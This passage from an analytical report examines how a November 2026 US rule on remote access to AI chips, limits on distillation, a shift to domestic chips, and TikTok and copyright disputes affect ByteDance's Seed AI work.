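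According to its own text, the rule took effect when it was published in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Morrison Foerster dates the publication to 19 November 2026. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press report from 16 November, described the rule as effective immediately. Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days from publication, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

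The bureau's rule is not a complete ban. Applications will be considered case by case, and officials could in principle take into account whether the customer distills American models, which would give ByteDance's policy some value. But the rule's stated concern is that advanced models could support military and intelligence work, and it mentions "algorithmic theft" only as one example of what such models might be used for. An official with that concern would have little reason to care that Seed had not trained its model on Claude's answers.

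Bessent's Treasury and the White House's National Security Council helped write the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, that they had never before seen the bureau issue a rule it had not written. In July, the Treasury had threatened individual companies over distillation but had not acted. Its first major restriction after that applied to every large Chinese AI developer, whether or not the developer had been accused of distillation.

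The administration announced the rule despite trade tensions, on the day Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi Jinping. Nvidia, one of ByteDance's more powerful suppliers, had opposed such restrictions, but its influence was weaker than usual, so ByteDance had less help than it might have expected. Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive four days before the announcement, after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

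### How much computing ByteDance uses abroad

ByteDance has not published how many chips it rents or owns outside China, but reports about its suppliers suggest a very large number. According to 황, the Financial Times reported in November 2025 that ByteDance and Alibaba were training models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Press reports in March 2026 said ByteDance was planning with a cloud company to install about 36,000 B200s in Malaysia. That project alone, if completed, would exceed the new threshold more than a hundred times over.

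DayOne, a Singapore data-centre operator with large sites in the Malaysian state of Johor, got 69% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 from a single customer, which Reuters presumes is ByteDance, according to 황. In October DayOne raised about $3.67 billion more to expand in Johor. Thailand also approved a TikTok infrastructure project this year worth 842 billion baht ($24.8 billion), according to Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply*. That is nearly as much as ByteDance's entire 2026 budget for AI infrastructure, although the company will presumably spread the Thai investment over several years.

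These figures cover more than Seed's work. TikTok needs servers near its users to store and recommend videos, and the rule exempts commercial recommender systems like TikTok's. In *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026), industry sources similarly say that data centres in Malaysia that serve social media and online shopping may be less exposed. The exemption helps ByteDance more than Moonshot, which has no comparable business, but it doesn't cover training Seed's models or running a ByteDance chatbot on rented chips.

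The exemption may be hard to police at a company like ByteDance. The same chips could rank TikTok videos during the day and train a language model at night. That change of use would need a licence, but a landlord who supplies only the building and electricity might not notice it. Officials would probably have to rely on records from ByteDance or its cloud suppliers, and many officials already distrust the company's assurances about TikTok.

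Existing capacity is probably safer than planned capacity. A data centre that keeps serving ByteDance without a licence after February would "face future export restrictions", which threatens its next shipment of chips more than the chips it already has. An operator that earned most of its money from ByteDance might decide that losing ByteDance would be worse than the restrictions. Morrison Foerster also considers the bureau's claims about the legal status of earlier deployments open to challenge. However, chips go out of date within a few years, and an operator that could not replace them would gradually become useless to Seed.

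New projects were already in difficulty by the end of November. According to an industry insider quoted by Yicai Global, Nvidia had told Dell and Supermicro, which build servers around its chips, that it was suspending shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Yicai Global also reports that lenders delayed extending loans to a company with a Malaysian data centre and many Chinese clients. A former manager of a Malaysian project told Mustaffa that up to half of the future capacity signed for in Southeast Asia "may not happen". These are individual anonymous accounts given within days of the rule, so the size of the effect is very uncertain, but they agree on its direction.

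Rental prices suggest a milder effect so far. The hourly rental price of Nvidia's B300, a newer chip than the B200, fell from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19 on 24 November, according to an index cited by The Business Times. *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026) describes Asian operators trying to sell capacity to American customers. The 7% fall is small given that the region may lose its Chinese customers. Some of those customers may have kept prices up by renting what they could before the rule began, since Reuters had reported a rush for capacity on 12 November.

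Malaysia is unlikely to shelter ByteDance. On 24 November, Washington put Megaspeed and six related companies on the Entity List, and Malaysia moved to tell data centres not to serve them. CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reported the government's position within two days of the announcement. The Business Times cites an earlier New York Times report that one of the six, Speedmatrix, had run Nvidia chips in Johor for Alibaba. The administration had now used the Entity List over smuggled chips, but still not over distillation.

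### Two pressures on Chinese developers

The remote-access rule affected Chinese developers just as American companies were making their models harder to distill. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes this as a squeeze on both chips and tokens. The two pressures affect companies differently, and Z.AI (Zhipu) faces both.

Z.AI planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November but missed the date. A person familiar with the matter told The Business Times that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were part of the reason. Z.AI then hoped to finish the model by the end of the year, but the source said the chip restrictions could push the launch into the first quarter of 2027 or later. On 23 November, the company released GLM-5.4, an extension of an older 750-billion-parameter model. Z.AI says design changes let it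 perform as well as models three or four times its size.

The claim about distillation comes from one anonymous source, who called it only a partial cause. Large training runs are often late for ordinary technical reasons, and a developer may prefer to blame outside obstacles. But Z.AI is one of the six companies in the September advisory, so a source close to the company would gain little by admitting that it needed American models' answers. The story is therefore quite good evidence that Anthropic's and OpenAI's defences have begun to affect release dates.

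Moonshot estimates that its major releases could take twice as long without any overseas computing. This estimate concerns only the chip rule, and it is a worst case because Moonshot's suppliers might still get licences.

Seed has little to lose from the first pressure. As long as its researchers follow the no-distillation rule, its training data stays the same even if Anthropic hides more of Claude's reasoning or bans another ten thousand accounts. Seed may gain on competitors that relied on Claude. Zhang may not have foreseen this supply problem, which arrived within four months of the July meeting, but his refusal to distill protected ByteDance from it.

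Chips are a bigger problem for Seed because it has to replace distilled data with its own. Take Zhu Wenjia's estimate of 1,000 trillion generated tokens for 100 trillion usable ones. A model that uses 50 billion parameters per token needs about two operations per parameter to generate one, so the total would be

$$2 \times (5 \times 10^{10}) \times 10^{15} = 10^{26}$$

This is slightly more than the training run in the earlier example. Seed would need to do that work on its own or rented chips, and the remote-access rule covers running advanced models as well as training them. A company distilling someone else's model could buy a few trillion tokens from it and would avoid much of that work.

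ByteDance can afford more computing than Z.AI or Moonshot, so it may still come out ahead of them. But the no-distillation rule gives it only partial protection against American pressure. The rule removes Seed's dependence on American models but increases its need for chips, which Washington can restrict without proving misconduct.

### Training on Chinese chips

ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba are redirecting part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and computing services to Chinese alternatives, according to four people familiar with the plans cited in Reuters' *Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips after US curbs* (2026). None of the three appears to be giving up Nvidia altogether.

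In December Yicai Global reported that ByteDance had finished pretraining its Seed-OSS language models on Chinese-made chips. The company expects this work to prepare it for larger training runs on the next generation of Chinese processors. It is also redesigning its training systems and models to get more out of each chip.

This is an achievement, because pretraining a model on new hardware is harder than running a finished one. Thousands of chips have to exchange results constantly for weeks, and a fault in one can interrupt all of them. But Seed-OSS may be much smaller than the models ByteDance most wants to build. The version released in August 2025 had 36 billion parameters and was trained on 12 trillion tokens, which took about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations. If the models trained on Chinese chips were similar in size, the frontier run described above would need about 35 times as much computing.

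The brokerage Citic Securities expects Chinese chips to meet the needs of more large models in 2027, for both training and everyday use. DeepSeek's recent work offers some support for this forecast. Yicai Global reports that in one operation, DeepSeek's software reached up to 98.5% of the theoretical top speed of Huawei's Ascend 950 chip. That operation is part of how a finished model reads a user's prompt, so the figure does not measure how well the chip would train a new model. An industry insider told Yicai Global that Chinese companies would build with domestic servers next year even if this meant moving more slowly and earning less.

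Designing its own chips may not be an easy way for ByteDance to avoid US chip restrictions. Press reports in February 2026 said the company was in talks with Samsung to make an AI chip for it, though ByteDance disputed them. Chip factories already have to presume that an advanced processor is a restricted data-centre chip unless they can show otherwise. The November rule gives them fewer ways to show this when the designer is from a country that faces a licence requirement, and using a foreign subsidiary doesn't help if the parent is in China. ByteDance could use a Chinese factory, but it would compete with Huawei and others for limited capacity.

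### TikTok, military links and Hollywood

The 2024 law that forced TikTok's restructuring remains the most specific legal risk to ByteDance in the United States. Congress named ByteDance in the law, which also covers the company's other apps and websites, so the government could try to apply it to a Seed-based assistant if ByteDance offered one to Americans. App stores and hosting companies that break the law risk a fine of up to $5,000 per American user, or up to $5 billion for an assistant with a million American users.

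The joint venture that took over TikTok's American operations in January 2026 greatly reduced the immediate danger. But the law also requires that any sale end cooperation over the recommendation algorithm, and the new venture licenses its algorithm from ByteDance. President Trump accepted this arrangement, but a later administration could reconsider it. ByteDance's refusal to copy Claude would be irrelevant to whether the company still influences what Americans see.

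The public case that ByteDance helps China's military is weaker. The Pentagon's January 2025 list of what it calls Chinese military companies included Tencent but not ByteDance. Since June 2026 the Pentagon has been barred from signing contracts with listed companies, but listing does not freeze their assets. Critics of ByteDance usually cite Chinese laws that require companies to help the security services, and the 1% stake and board seat that a state-backed investor took in its main Chinese subsidiary in 2021. These facts raise concerns about government influence but do not show that ByteDance works for the military. Alleged military support did lead to Zhipu's listing and to the one prepared for DeepSeek, so officials who found such evidence against ByteDance would not need to mention distillation.

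Film studios could restrict ByteDance's AI business without US government action. In February 2026, days after the release of Seedance 2.0, Disney sent ByteDance a cease-and-desist letter over videos of its characters, and the Motion Picture Association demanded that the company stop. ByteDance promised stronger safeguards. American courts can award up to $150,000 for each wilfully infringed work, so a case covering 1,000 films and programmes could cost ByteDance up to $150 million. The company could easily pay that, but an order to withdraw Seedance from the American market would damage its most successful AI model.
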